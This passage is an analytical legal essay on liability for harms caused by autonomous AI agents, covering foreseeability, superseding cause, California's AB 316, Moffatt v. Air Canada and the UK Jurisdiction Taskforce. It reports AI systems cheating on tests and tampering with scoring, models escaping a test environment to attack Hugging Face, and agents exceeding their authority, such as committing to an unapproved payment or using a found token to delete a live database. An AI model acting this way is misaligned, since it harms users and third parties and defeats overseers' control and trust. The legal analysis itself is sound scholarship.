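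Vaid then varied what the agents saw. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. The twenty thousand agents were built on only six models, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models. But because Vaid controlled what each agent saw, the differences between the groups are good evidence that exposure caused the cheating.

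Even developers with full access to a model's programming may be unable to explain its tendencies. Anthropic had its own code and training records but could not identify a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. Its best, though unconfirmed, explanation for the differences between its models is reward hacking learned from flawed training tasks.

Scherer's claim is more accurate as a claim about who made the decisions. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it already had early versions of the tasks that teach a model to accept failure, but there was weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It trained one version with these tasks and another without them, and also penalized the second for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the tasks a mistake and thinks it probably contributed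 to the model's unusually bad behaviour. People at Anthropic made a choice that made recklessness more likely, although nobody there wrote a reckless goal into the software.

### Losing control of a system with the wrong goal

A mistaken goal does limited damage if someone can step in. For example, the company with the ticket agent can switch it off after an afternoon of bad results. Scherer therefore treats control as a separate problem and lists several ways to lose it, including malfunctions, security breaches, the speed of computers and flawed programming. Flawed programming interests him most because the loss of control may then be the direct but unintended result of a deliberate design choice.

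In Scherer's terms, the Hugging Face incident was a loss of local control (control by the people legally responsible for the system), or something close to it. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that OpenAI's employees neither directed nor oversaw the attack, and did not know about it for several days. OpenAI could still shut its models down, but its employees could not use that ability while they didn't know they needed to, so Scherer's definition should cover ignorance as well as inability. OpenAI never lost general control, since it could stop the models once it knew.

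The distinction also affects who can prevent further harm. After a loss of local control, a victim, a hosting company or a public authority may still be able to intervene if somebody tells them. If general control is lost, nobody can, and any further harm depends on the system's goals. Scherer is right that those goals may be harmless, but a company that has failed to specify what it wants from a ticket agent has little reason to be confident about the goals of a system it can't switch off.

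Speed can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. Scherer noted in 2016 that trading programs already acted too quickly for anyone to intervene in real time. The Cruise taxi's manoeuvre could not be reversed, but Scherer wrote that stock trades could be, at least in theory.

### Is this just faulty design?

A sceptical engineer might say that none of this is new. Cruise wrote a rule that was too broad, OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards, and Anthropic's partner misconfigured an exercise. Companies have always set bad targets and built products that fail in unusual conditions, and nobody needed a theory of machine goals to deal with those problems.

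*OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its own report that it saw models getting out of their test environment in late May and let the evaluation run. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if its partner had isolated the exercises as intended. A safety inspector from any other industry would recognise these as failures of ordinary care.

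Comparisons between companies also support it. In December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan reported in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often AI agents cheated on ordinary tasks, as a share of runs averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost eighty times Astra's. If some developers can get the rate below 1%, the others can't easily claim that the technology makes cheating unavoidable.

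These rates, however, combine several kinds of conduct that Gray Swan counts as cheating, including tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. An average can also hide a fault concentrated in one scenario. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score only 4%, but that would alarm anyone whose work resembled that scenario. Results also vary with the test. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic did best in Gray Swan's comparison, but all five of their models that Britain's AI Security Institute examined in cybersecurity tests tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

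The objection is less convincing when it comes to repairs. If a missing requirement were the whole problem, adding it should solve the problem. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested this by giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 attempts. One set did not mention cheating. Another told the models to solve the task legitimately and not to search the internet for the solution. The strictest listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with no warning to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating under those instructions, and for four models a warning increased the cheating. Some of the cheating also shifted from web searches, which the instructions named, to probing the test's own infrastructure.

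A system that searches for ways to raise its score can exploit another flaw in the scoring when developers fix one, and the better it searches, the more flaws it will find. This is the main way these failures differ from older design faults such as a faulty brake, which doesn't start failing somewhere else because it was inspected. Developers can't just remove the flaws they know about, because a more capable model may find flaws that the previous one missed.

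Testing also gives developers less protection than it does with ordinary products. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how severe Mythos 5's misalignment was. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests but expects that other gaps remain. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticises OpenAI for treating its problem as "mostly prosaic". In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that the company's report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, without which outsiders can't easily judge whether better security would be enough.

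The sceptical engineer is mostly right about specification gaps. A manager who has worked in a call centre could predict the effect of rewarding closed tickets, and a simple question would have exposed the problem with Cruise's rule. Instruction gaps are usually ordinary failures of communication. Training gaps are different, because a developer can write a sensible target, give a clear instruction and still release a model with a tendency that nobody has looked for. Even then, the developer chose the training tasks, the tests and the access the model would have. Whether those choices make the resulting harm foreseeable in law depends on how a court describes the harm.

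## Is a harm foreseeable when the particular act was not?

Suppose the tenant sues the developer over the stove fire and both sides agree on the facts. The developer's lawyer argues that no reasonable engineer would have anticipated an agent using a stove to replace a broken boiler. The tenant's lawyer says that software in control of a stove left it on while someone was asleep, which any engineer would have anticipated. Both descriptions are true, and the court's choice of description may decide the case.

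| Description of the accident | Would a reasonable developer have anticipated it? |
|---|---|
| A home agent injures somebody | Yes, but this gives the developer no idea what to guard against |
| An agent that controls a stove starts a fire | Yes |
| An agent uses a stove to heat a room | Perhaps |
| An agent uses a stove to heat a room because the boiler has failed and the tenant asked for cheap heat | Almost certainly not |

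Adding details to the description of an event can never make it more likely, so a defendant can make almost any accident look unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail. Nobody could predict that a driver would drop a sandwich at 4.12 p.m. and hit a particular cyclist, but courts readily find it foreseeable that careless drivers will hit cyclists. The details seem more relevant with an autonomous system because the harm often comes about in a new way, which expert witnesses can truthfully say no one predicted.

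The description also affects whether the developer was careless. In the earlier example, a $20 cut-off switch was worth fitting because it prevented an expected loss of $40 a stove. Suppose that the fires, which do $2 million of harm each, could start in 40 different ways, each with a probability of one in 2 million. The expected loss from any one of them is

1/2,000,000 × $2,000,000 = $1

One $20 switch prevents all 40 possible fires, so the developer should compare its price with the $40 total. A developer who considered each fire separately would reject the switch every time. The developer need not have imagined every fire, as long as a reasonable developer would have expected fires at roughly that rate.

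### The kind of harm and the manner in which it happens

English and American courts generally require that the kind of harm was foreseeable, but not exactly how it came about. The leading British case is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Post Office workmen in Edinburgh took a break and left a manhole open under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. An eight-year-old boy went in, a lamp fell down the hole, and the paraffin vaporised and exploded. The boy fell in and was severely burned. The Scottish courts rejected the claim because such an explosion was very unlikely. The House of Lords, then the highest court in the UK, allowed it because anyone could foresee a child getting burned by a lamp. Lord Reid wrote that the lamp was "a known source of danger" that had "behaved in an unpredictable way".

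In *Jolley v Sutton* (2000), a London council left a rotten boat beside a block of flats. Two teenagers jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them, paralysing him. The council admitted that it should have removed the boat, but argued that the only foreseeable accident was a child falling through the planks. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the House of Lords described the foreseeable harm more broadly, as children meddling with the boat and getting hurt. Lord Hoffmann warned against underestimating children's "ingenuity in finding unexpected ways of doing mischief". An agent that searches for ways to raise its score can also find unexpected ways of doing harm.

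Lord Hoffmann also said that the description should follow the risk that the defendant ought to have foreseen. In the United States, section 29 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* similarly limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, writes the Restatements to summarise the law, and courts may adopt them. In one of section 29's illustrations, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter was careless because the child might have shot someone, not because she might have dropped the gun, so the hunter is not liable for the broken toe, however easy it was to foresee.

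This rule leaves room for argument about how to describe the harm. A year after *Hughes*, in *Doughty v Turner*, a factory worker knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. A splash was foreseeable. Instead, the heat changed the cover chemically, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because it considered an eruption different in kind from a splash. A judge who described the harm as burns from hot liquid could easily have decided the other way. The Restatement's commentary accepts that some cases allow several plausible descriptions and leaves the choice to the jury.

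The stove fire is closer to *Hughes*. Everyone knows that a hot stove can start a fire, and the only surprise was that the agent switched it on. In *Doughty*, by contrast, nobody in the factory knew that the cover could react in that way.

Under both Lord Hoffmann's approach and section 29, much depends on which precaution the tenant says the developer should have taken. If it is a cut-off switch, the fire clearly falls within the risk, because the switch guards against a stove being on unattended, whatever the cause. If the tenant says instead that the developer should have trained the agent on homes with broken boilers, the risk is much narrower, and the developer can reasonably argue that this situation was hard to foresee. Developers use other safeguards, such as human approval and monitoring, because they cannot list everything an agent might do, so a developer that left these out can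 hardly argue that the act was too surprising.

### Is the machine's learning a superseding cause?

A developer might admit to being careless and still deny responsibility for the result. If the agent kept learning after its release, from homes and people the developer never saw, the developer could argue that this learning produced the behaviour that caused the fire and was therefore a superseding cause. Scherer raised this possibility in 2016. Abungu reports that the legal scholar Mark Chinen thinks a system's independent development can cut the link between any human decision and the harm. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland go further, suggesting that a machine's unforeseeable acts will often break the chain of causation even when a person made a mistake in handling it.

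*Hughes* offers this argument a little support, since Lord Reid accepted that a new and unexpected factor could sometimes be the real cause of an accident. But courts are reluctant to excuse a defendant because of a later event when the defendant was careless precisely because that event might happen. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers supervising young offenders on an island went to bed, and seven of the offenders escaped and damaged a yacht. The Home Office argued that it was not responsible for what they chose to do. The House of Lords let the claim go ahead, because people escaping from an island were very likely to take a boat. A developer who designed a system to learn will struggle to show that its learning broke the chain of causation, given that even deliberate human acts did not break it in *Dorset Yacht*.

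The argument is stronger if someone else changed the system, for example if the landlord retrained the agent on data from other flats or switched off a requirement for the tenant's approval. Abungu would let juries consider whether such changes went far enough to excuse the developer. In England, the question will probably depend on the facts and require expert evidence, according to *AI and liability*, Mishcon de Reya's analysis of the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement. Paying an expert to reconstruct what a machine learned might cost a tenant with modest injuries more than the claim is worth.

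### Does foreseeability fail for autonomous machines?

Curtis Karnow, a California judge who has written on robots and tort law, doubts that existing law can cope with truly autonomous machines. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) summarises his argument. Negligence and the various forms of strict liability all depend to some extent on foreseeability. Small differences can greatly change how a complex robot interacts with a complex environment, so neither the robot's acts nor the resulting harms are foreseeable in the sense the law requires.

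Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar who takes a law-and-economics approach, disagrees. As Abungu reports, Herbosch thinks a developer or user can be liable if a reasonable person in that position would have foreseen the category of harm. AI will make surprising mistakes, but he thinks that calls for targeted refinements of negligence law rather than a new system.

Herbosch's argument is the stronger one for most accidents. Karnow's point about complexity shows that nobody can predict a robot's exact movements, but *Hughes* and *Jolley* don't require such precise prediction. A robot that moves heavy boxes can crush people, whatever computation directs it. The incidents described so far also involve familiar kinds of harm, such as a fire, a pedestrian dragged under a car, a break-in to a company's computers and the deletion of a colleague's file. Some had new causes, but a careless or dishonest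 person could have caused much the same harm.

Karnow's view would be more persuasive if a machine caused a kind of harm that nobody knew about. Erdélyi and Erdélyi think some systems could cause such harm, especially when many parts interact to produce it. They propose a guarantee fund, paid for at least partly by the AI industry, to compensate people whose claims would be hopeless or too expensive to pursue in court. They compare it to the schemes that help maintain trust in the financial system. The fund would be useful even if new kinds of harm were rare, because it would also cover claims that are merely too complex to prove.

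### Abungu's proposal for American courts

Herbosch's approach helps only if a court adopts the broader description. Abungu is mainly concerned that judges will adopt the narrow one when deciding whether the developer owed a duty, and so dismiss the claim before a jury hears it.

The risk varies by state. Courts in Oregon effectively presume foreseeability at the duty stage, and Abungu would keep their approach. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty but allow policy considerations to displace it. Abungu would accept only extraordinary considerations, such as national security. The largest change would come in states such as New York, where, according to Abungu, judges examine the particular facts before recognising a duty. Abungu wants them to treat as foreseeable any personal injury caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent. Juries in every state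 would still decide breach and proximate cause on the detailed facts.

Abungu tests this on a hospital agent that schedules operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient in critical condition down the list, and the patient dies. In a court that examines the particular facts, the developer could argue that the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, which no reasonable developer would have anticipated. That argument might end the case. Under Abungu's rule, the family would only have to show that a malfunction, misuse or misalignment of the agent led to a personal injury. A jury would then consider whether the developer had tested the agent properly and whether the death was too remote.

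The justification is that developers chose to build opaque and unpredictable systems, so they should not benefit when this makes a claim hard to bring. Abungu finds a precedent in American cases where courts made defendants disprove responsibility because their own conduct had made it hard to prove. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not show whose shot had hit him. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his.

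Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object more generally to taking foreseeability out of the duty question. They think it is unreasonable to hold people responsible for harms they could not foresee, and that doing so won't make them more careful, since nobody can take precautions against a danger they haven't imagined. Abungu replies that foreseeability would still matter at the later stages, and that compensating victims is a worthwhile aim in itself. Developers might also take general precautions, such as using more transparent models. Abungu also answers the objection that more liability would discourage useful inventions, arguing that the change would apply only to personal injuries from highly autonomous agents and that careful developers could still win their cases.

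The proposal would not settle which description is right. The hospital agent's developer could make the same argument about proximate cause, where, by Abungu's own account, an unexpected chain of events can defeat a claim. But the timing still matters, because a family whose claim survives an early motion to dismiss can usually demand the developer's internal documents, which may show that its engineers had seen similar errors. A ruling that there was no duty could prevent the family from getting those documents.

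### Dividing responsibility between several people

A broad description of the harm is less useful when several people could be to blame. The developer, the landlord and the tenant could all have foreseen that an agent with control of a stove might start a fire. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that such general foreseeability can help establish a duty of care, but argues that it cannot divide fault among the people involved.

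Yao suggests using the log of a person's interaction with an agent to find where the agent departed from what the person had authorised. In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman had authorised it to contact people, but not to make that commitment.

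Yao distinguishes three types of interaction and compares them with relationships that courts already understand.

| Type of interaction | Example | Law that Yao would draw on |
|---|---|---|
| A person controls each step and uses the AI as a tool | A search engine query | Product defects and failure to warn |
| A person and an AI divide the planning and the carrying out of a task | A lawyer files a brief that cites cases invented by ChatGPT | Independent contractors, professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation |
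| The AI changes its aims or acts without checking with the person | A companion chatbot drifts into encouraging self-harm | Employees who depart from their jobs, and strict product liability |

The comparison with employees comes from a rule that an employer is liable for wrongs an employee commits on the job, but usually not for those committed while the employee has substantially departed from the job for their own purposes. A single incident can also move from one type to another. The stove agent was doing the tenant's task while it compared heating costs, but began to drift when it switched on the stove without asking.

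Yao is right that a test everyone fails cannot show who was most at fault, but the log alone won't always show that either. It would record when the agent switched on the stove, but not that the landlord had known for weeks that the boiler was unreliable. Such details should not defeat the tenant's claim, but they are very useful for dividing the loss. If a jury had to divide $1 million between the developer and the landlord, knowing about the boiler might raise the landlord's share from $100,000 to $500,000. So a court can describe the harm broadly when it decides whether anyone is liable, and still look closely at what each person knew when it decides how much each should pay.

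### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The Taskforce's final statement of 7 July 2026 is the fullest account so far of how English courts might deal with these questions. It doesn't bind the courts, and the Taskforce warns readers not to rely on it in "any particular circumstances", but judges may well follow it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that English judges have adopted the Taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce's work, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), and the law firm Mills & Reeve expects the new statement to shape judges' thinking.

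Many disputes will never raise foreseeability in negligence, because the parties have a contract. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that the draft expected negligence claims to be comparatively rare. In the stove case, the landlord could sue the developer under their contract, and the tenant could sue the landlord under the lease. A friend sleeping on the tenant's sofa would have no contract to sue under and would have to claim in negligence or product liability.

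When negligence does matter, the Taskforce's answer depends partly on what the defendant made. The developer of a narrow-purpose application, such as a radiology tool, is a more likely defendant than the developer of a foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which other companies build products. The radiology company knows who will use its tool and how a missed tumour could harm a patient. According to A&O Shearman, a developer might also take on a duty of care by continuing to issue software updates, or face liability for having created a "source of danger".

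Foundation model developers are unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable uses that companies further down the supply chain failed to test properly, according to Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, which discusses the draft. This makes sense when another company turns the model into a product, since that company decides whether the model will control a stove. A company that runs its own model gets much less protection. When OpenAI tested the models that attacked Hugging Face, it was both the developer and the deployer, so no one further down the chain could have tested them.

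The Taskforce expects the developer or deployer to be liable for a system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable" (quoted in Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The Taskforce's statement contrasts these acts with misuse by bad actors. English courts are generally reluctant to hold one person liable for another's deliberate wrong, but no other person commits a deliberate wrong when a machine acts by itself.

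According to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), whether an autonomous act was unforeseeable depends on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and the supervision that people exercised or should have exercised. In the stove case, all three factors favour the tenant because the developer knew that the agent could operate the stove, the agent made its own plans, and nobody was supervising it at two in the morning. The result could be different for a radiology tool if a doctor had promised to check every scan and then stopped.

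These factors lead to nearly the opposite of Karnow's conclusion that autonomy makes harm harder to foresee. The law firm Pinsent Masons takes the Taskforce to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does in autonomous mode. The Taskforce's view is more convincing, because a developer who gives a machine more freedom has more reason to expect that it will sometimes do something unwanted.

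But the words "acts of the kind in question" leave open how broadly the act should be described. They also refer to kinds of act, whereas *Hughes* and *Jolley* concern kinds of harm. Burning a sleeping tenant is a familiar kind of harm, even if it results from an unusual kind of act, such as switching on a stove to replace a boiler. A developer could use the Taskforce's wording to bring back the narrow description. English judges could avoid this by reading that wording together with *Hughes*, especially since, as Abungu notes, they often favour claimants on foreseeability in personal injury cases.

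### Do published incidents put later defendants on notice?

A harm that no one could have foreseen may become foreseeable once people learn how it happens. In 1947 two hospital patients in England became paralysed after spinal anaesthetics. The hospital had stored the glass ampoules of anaesthetic in disinfectant, which had seeped in through cracks too fine to see. The medical profession learned of this danger only in 1951, so in *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954) the Court of Appeal held that the hospital was not negligent. Lord Justice Denning wrote, "We must not look at the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles." A hospital that stored its ampoules in the same way after 1951 could not have argued that the danger was unknown.

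*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to agents. It argues that because published reports describe agents that exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions, a company that deploys an agent now knows, or ought to know, that this can happen. Since only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, the paper treats a particular agent's unpredictability as part of the foreseeable risk. The argument is especially strong in Australia, where a risk counts as foreseeable unless it is "far-fetched or fanciful".

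California is now making a similar argument against OpenAI. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the Hugging Face attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous in a flawed and exploitable testing environment" (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). It also alleges that the company ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and argues that OpenAI should have expected trouble because the models were unpredictable.

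OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the attorney general's choice of defendant, but the reply would also help a future claimant show that any major lab should have anticipated this kind of failure. The suit may not settle how foreseeability works in an injury claim, because California is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not for negligence.

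What a company knew includes incidents it kept to itself. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, OpenAI knew of more than 50 incidents that other companies could not have learned from. A small firm that deployed an agent that summer could reasonably say it knew less about the danger than OpenAI did. A tenant could say so with even more reason, since ordinary people don't read technical reports about AI tests.

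Defendants will also argue that the earlier incidents were different. American courts usually admit earlier accidents as evidence of notice only if they were substantially similar, which again raises the question of how generally to describe them. The Hugging Face attack would be good evidence against a laboratory whose model later broke out of a test and entered another company's computers. It would be very weak evidence in the stove case, although both incidents involve an agent that used its access in a way nobody had approved. A report of a home agent that left an oven on would help the tenant far more.

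### Would a broad description make every harm foreseeable?

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly the risk is described, and it seems most sensible to describe it by what people allowed the system to control. An agent that can operate a stove may start a fire, and one that can commit its user to payments, like Heyneman's, may agree to pay too much. These descriptions don't depend on why the agent acted, and a developer can use them to decide where to put a limit or an approval step. The broadest description would make the harm foreseeable, since everybody knows that an AI system might hurt someone, but it gives a developer no guidance and so is a poor basis for calling the developer careless. The narrowest description would excuse nearly everyone.

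They also leave out some harms. In the earlier example, the injury caused by a neighbour's dialysis machine stopping is neither a burn nor smoke inhalation.

Describing the risk this way gives developers of general-purpose agents less protection. An agent with full use of a computer can send messages, spend money and delete files, so a great many harms are foreseeable. Developers or their customers chose to give the agent that access, which weakens any complaint by developers that this is unfair.

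Foreseeability is also only part of the claim. Suppose the agent had asked permission to use the stove and warned of the fire risk, and the tenant had woken, read the message and agreed. The fire would have been just as foreseeable, but the tenant would have found it much harder to show that the developer was careless.

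## Can a defendant say that the AI acted on its own?

The developer of the stove agent could argue more simply that the agent lit the burner and nobody at the company told it to. That argument can mean several different things in law.

The developer might mean that the agent is responsible and that the tenant has therefore sued the wrong defendant. This argument fails under current law. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it and it owns no property.

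The developer might instead admit carelessness but argue that the agent's act was a superseding cause. Courts are unlikely to accept this when the agent's behaviour is the very danger the developer should have guarded against.

The developer might also mean that it took reasonable care. Perhaps it tested the agent thoroughly and fitted a cut-off switch, but the fire happened anyway. This is an ordinary answer to a negligence claim, and sometimes a good one. A court that dismisses all talk of autonomy as an excuse could overlook this answer.

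### California's AB 316

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316 added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46. The bill passed on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026.

In the stove case, this covers the developer, the landlord and the tenant. If smoke damaged the flat upstairs and the neighbour sued the tenant, the tenant couldn't blame the agent either. The definition of AI includes systems with "explicit or implicit objectives", so the section probably applies even when a system pursues a learned goal that nobody wrote down.

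The section preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", along with evidence that another person or entity was at fault. An affirmative defence is one the defendant must raise and prove. Claimants normally have to prove causation and foreseeability, so the wording is a little awkward, but it clearly lets defendants contest both.

The Senate added this wording late, in September, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025). Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had worried that judges would exclude all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The Senate Judiciary Committee had replied in its analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), that even without it, claimants would still have to prove every element of their case and defendants could still produce evidence against them.

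Suppose the tenant sues the developer for negligence in California.

| The developer's argument | Effect of AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent lit the burner by itself, so the agent is responsible | Barred |
| The agent's own learning was a superseding cause | Probably barred |
| The landlord retrained the agent and removed the approval step | Allowed |
| A faulty socket started the fire | Allowed |
| No reasonable developer would have foreseen such a fire | Allowed, but weak on these facts |
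| The company took reasonable care | Allowed |

The argument about the agent's learning is the hardest to classify. The developer would call it evidence about causation, which the section preserves. The tenant would reply that the section preserves only "other" defences, and that the learning argument is just the barred defence reworded. The tenant's reading seems better, because otherwise a developer could avoid the ban by rephrasing the same argument.

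The ban could also affect how much the tenant receives. In California, a defendant who shares the blame with others pays only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering. If a jury awarded $200,000 in such damages and the developer persuaded it to assign 30% of the blame to the agent, the tenant would lose $60,000, because the agent has no money. AB 316 should prevent this by making the jury divide the blame among people and organisations.

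Otherwise, AB 316 changes fairly little. The Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with the barred defence, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, said it would not make claimants' cases easier to prove. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted". It mainly saves claimants the expense of fighting the argument case by case. AB 316 does not settle how broadly a court should describe a foreseeable harm.

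### Air Canada's chatbot

Both California analyses cite the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as an example of a company trying this defence. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to another page on the site, they could not claim it after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights for a total of C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a partial refund.

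The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02. Air Canada had argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, that would also excuse it for what its human staff tell customers. The tribunal said the argument amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a phrase that news reports often attribute to the airline. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

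Rivers still had to decide whether Air Canada had been careless, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. He found that it had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The airline had not said what sort of chatbot it used or explained why customers should check one part of its website against another. A company that had tested its chatbot and monitored its answers would have a better defence. *Moffatt* is good authority against blaming the chatbot, but it doesn't make companies liable for every mistake a chatbot makes and, as a small-claims decision, it doesn't bind other courts.

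### Google's AI summaries

Reasonable care is no defence when the law doesn't require fault. On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I granted an interim injunction against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. According to the court's *Final Judgment* (2026), someone who searched for the publisher Verlagshaus24 and the German word for "scam" saw a summary saying that the publisher was known for dubious practices. The summary also linked the publisher to companies it had no connection with, and none of the web pages it cited mentioned such a link.

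Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically, that users could check the sources, and that it should be liable only after being told of an obvious violation. It didn't argue that the AI had acted on its own. The court held that the summary was Google's own statement, because the system had reorganised and reworded the material and added claims that the sources did not contain. The court also held Google responsible for the results because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms. This reasoning relies on control rather than foreseeability, so Google could be liable even if nobody there had anticipated a false statement about this publisher.

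The German text of the judgment states that this kind of liability doesn't depend on fault. The publisher asked the court to stop the statements, not to award compensation, and it is reasonable to order even a careful company to stop repeating something false. Under German law, a defendant normally has to pay damages for a wrong of this kind only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so the ruling doesn't mean that Google must pay for every false summary.

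The court also gave the summary less protection as free speech because an algorithm had produced it, so it did not express anyone's convictions. The court could still call it Google's own statement, because a company can be responsible for publishing something that none of its employees believe. Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management.

### Ferguson's objection to "rogue" AI

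Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which is investigating several AI developers. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, reports his remarks at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Ferguson promised to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools", and said that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He added that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, its records later showed that it had done what it was told.

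Ferguson is right that a company should not be able to shift responsibility to its software. But his account of the facts is too sweeping. Nobody told OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, for example. It would also be unwise to make responsibility depend on whether the machine followed instructions, because a company could then escape responsibility by proving that its machine had not. A company that gives a machine access to other people's property is at least as responsible when the machine doesn't follow instructions as when it does.

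The remarks were not a formal statement of law, and Ferguson's record suggests he would not hold developers liable for everything. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, Ferguson thought penalising the developer of a general tool because other people could use it to deceive would stretch the agency's powers and discourage innovation. That case concerned misuse by customers, so it doesn't settle what should happen when a customer uses an agent properly and the agent does something that neither the customer nor the developer wanted.

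### Who was responsible for PocketOS's deleted database?

According to Brinsa, in late April 2026 PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, was using a Cursor coding agent that ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, which developers use to test changes away from the live system, when it had a problem with its credentials. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. This destroyed the live database and the backups stored near it. The deletion took about nine seconds, and no one had to confirm it.

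PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, and the agent later wrote a "confession" listing the principles it had violated. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, as are other explanations that language models give of their own behavior. Brinsa puts more weight on access, because the agent broke its instructions but never exceeded the access people had given it.

At least four companies could have prevented the loss. PocketOS could have kept the token where the agent couldn't read it and stored its backups elsewhere. The cloud provider could have required a second confirmation before deleting live data. Cursor could have made its agent ask a person before running any irreversible command. Anthropic could have trained its model to stop when it lacked permission instead of looking for another way in. If any one of these precautions would have saved the database, each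 company's failure to act was a factual cause of the loss, so causation alone can't show who was most at fault.

It is more useful to ask what each company knew and how easily it could have prevented the harm. PocketOS was in the best position to find out which tokens its agent could reach. The cloud provider knew less about the agent, but a confirmation step is easy to add and also protects against human mistakes. The provider could reply that customers want to automate their work and must look after their own tokens. Cursor and Anthropic had no reason to know about this particular token, although any maker of coding agents should expect those agents to come across passwords and keys. On these facts, PocketOS and the cloud provider probably deserve most of the blame, followed by Cursor. Anthropic's share would rise if the company knew that the model often worked around missing permissions.

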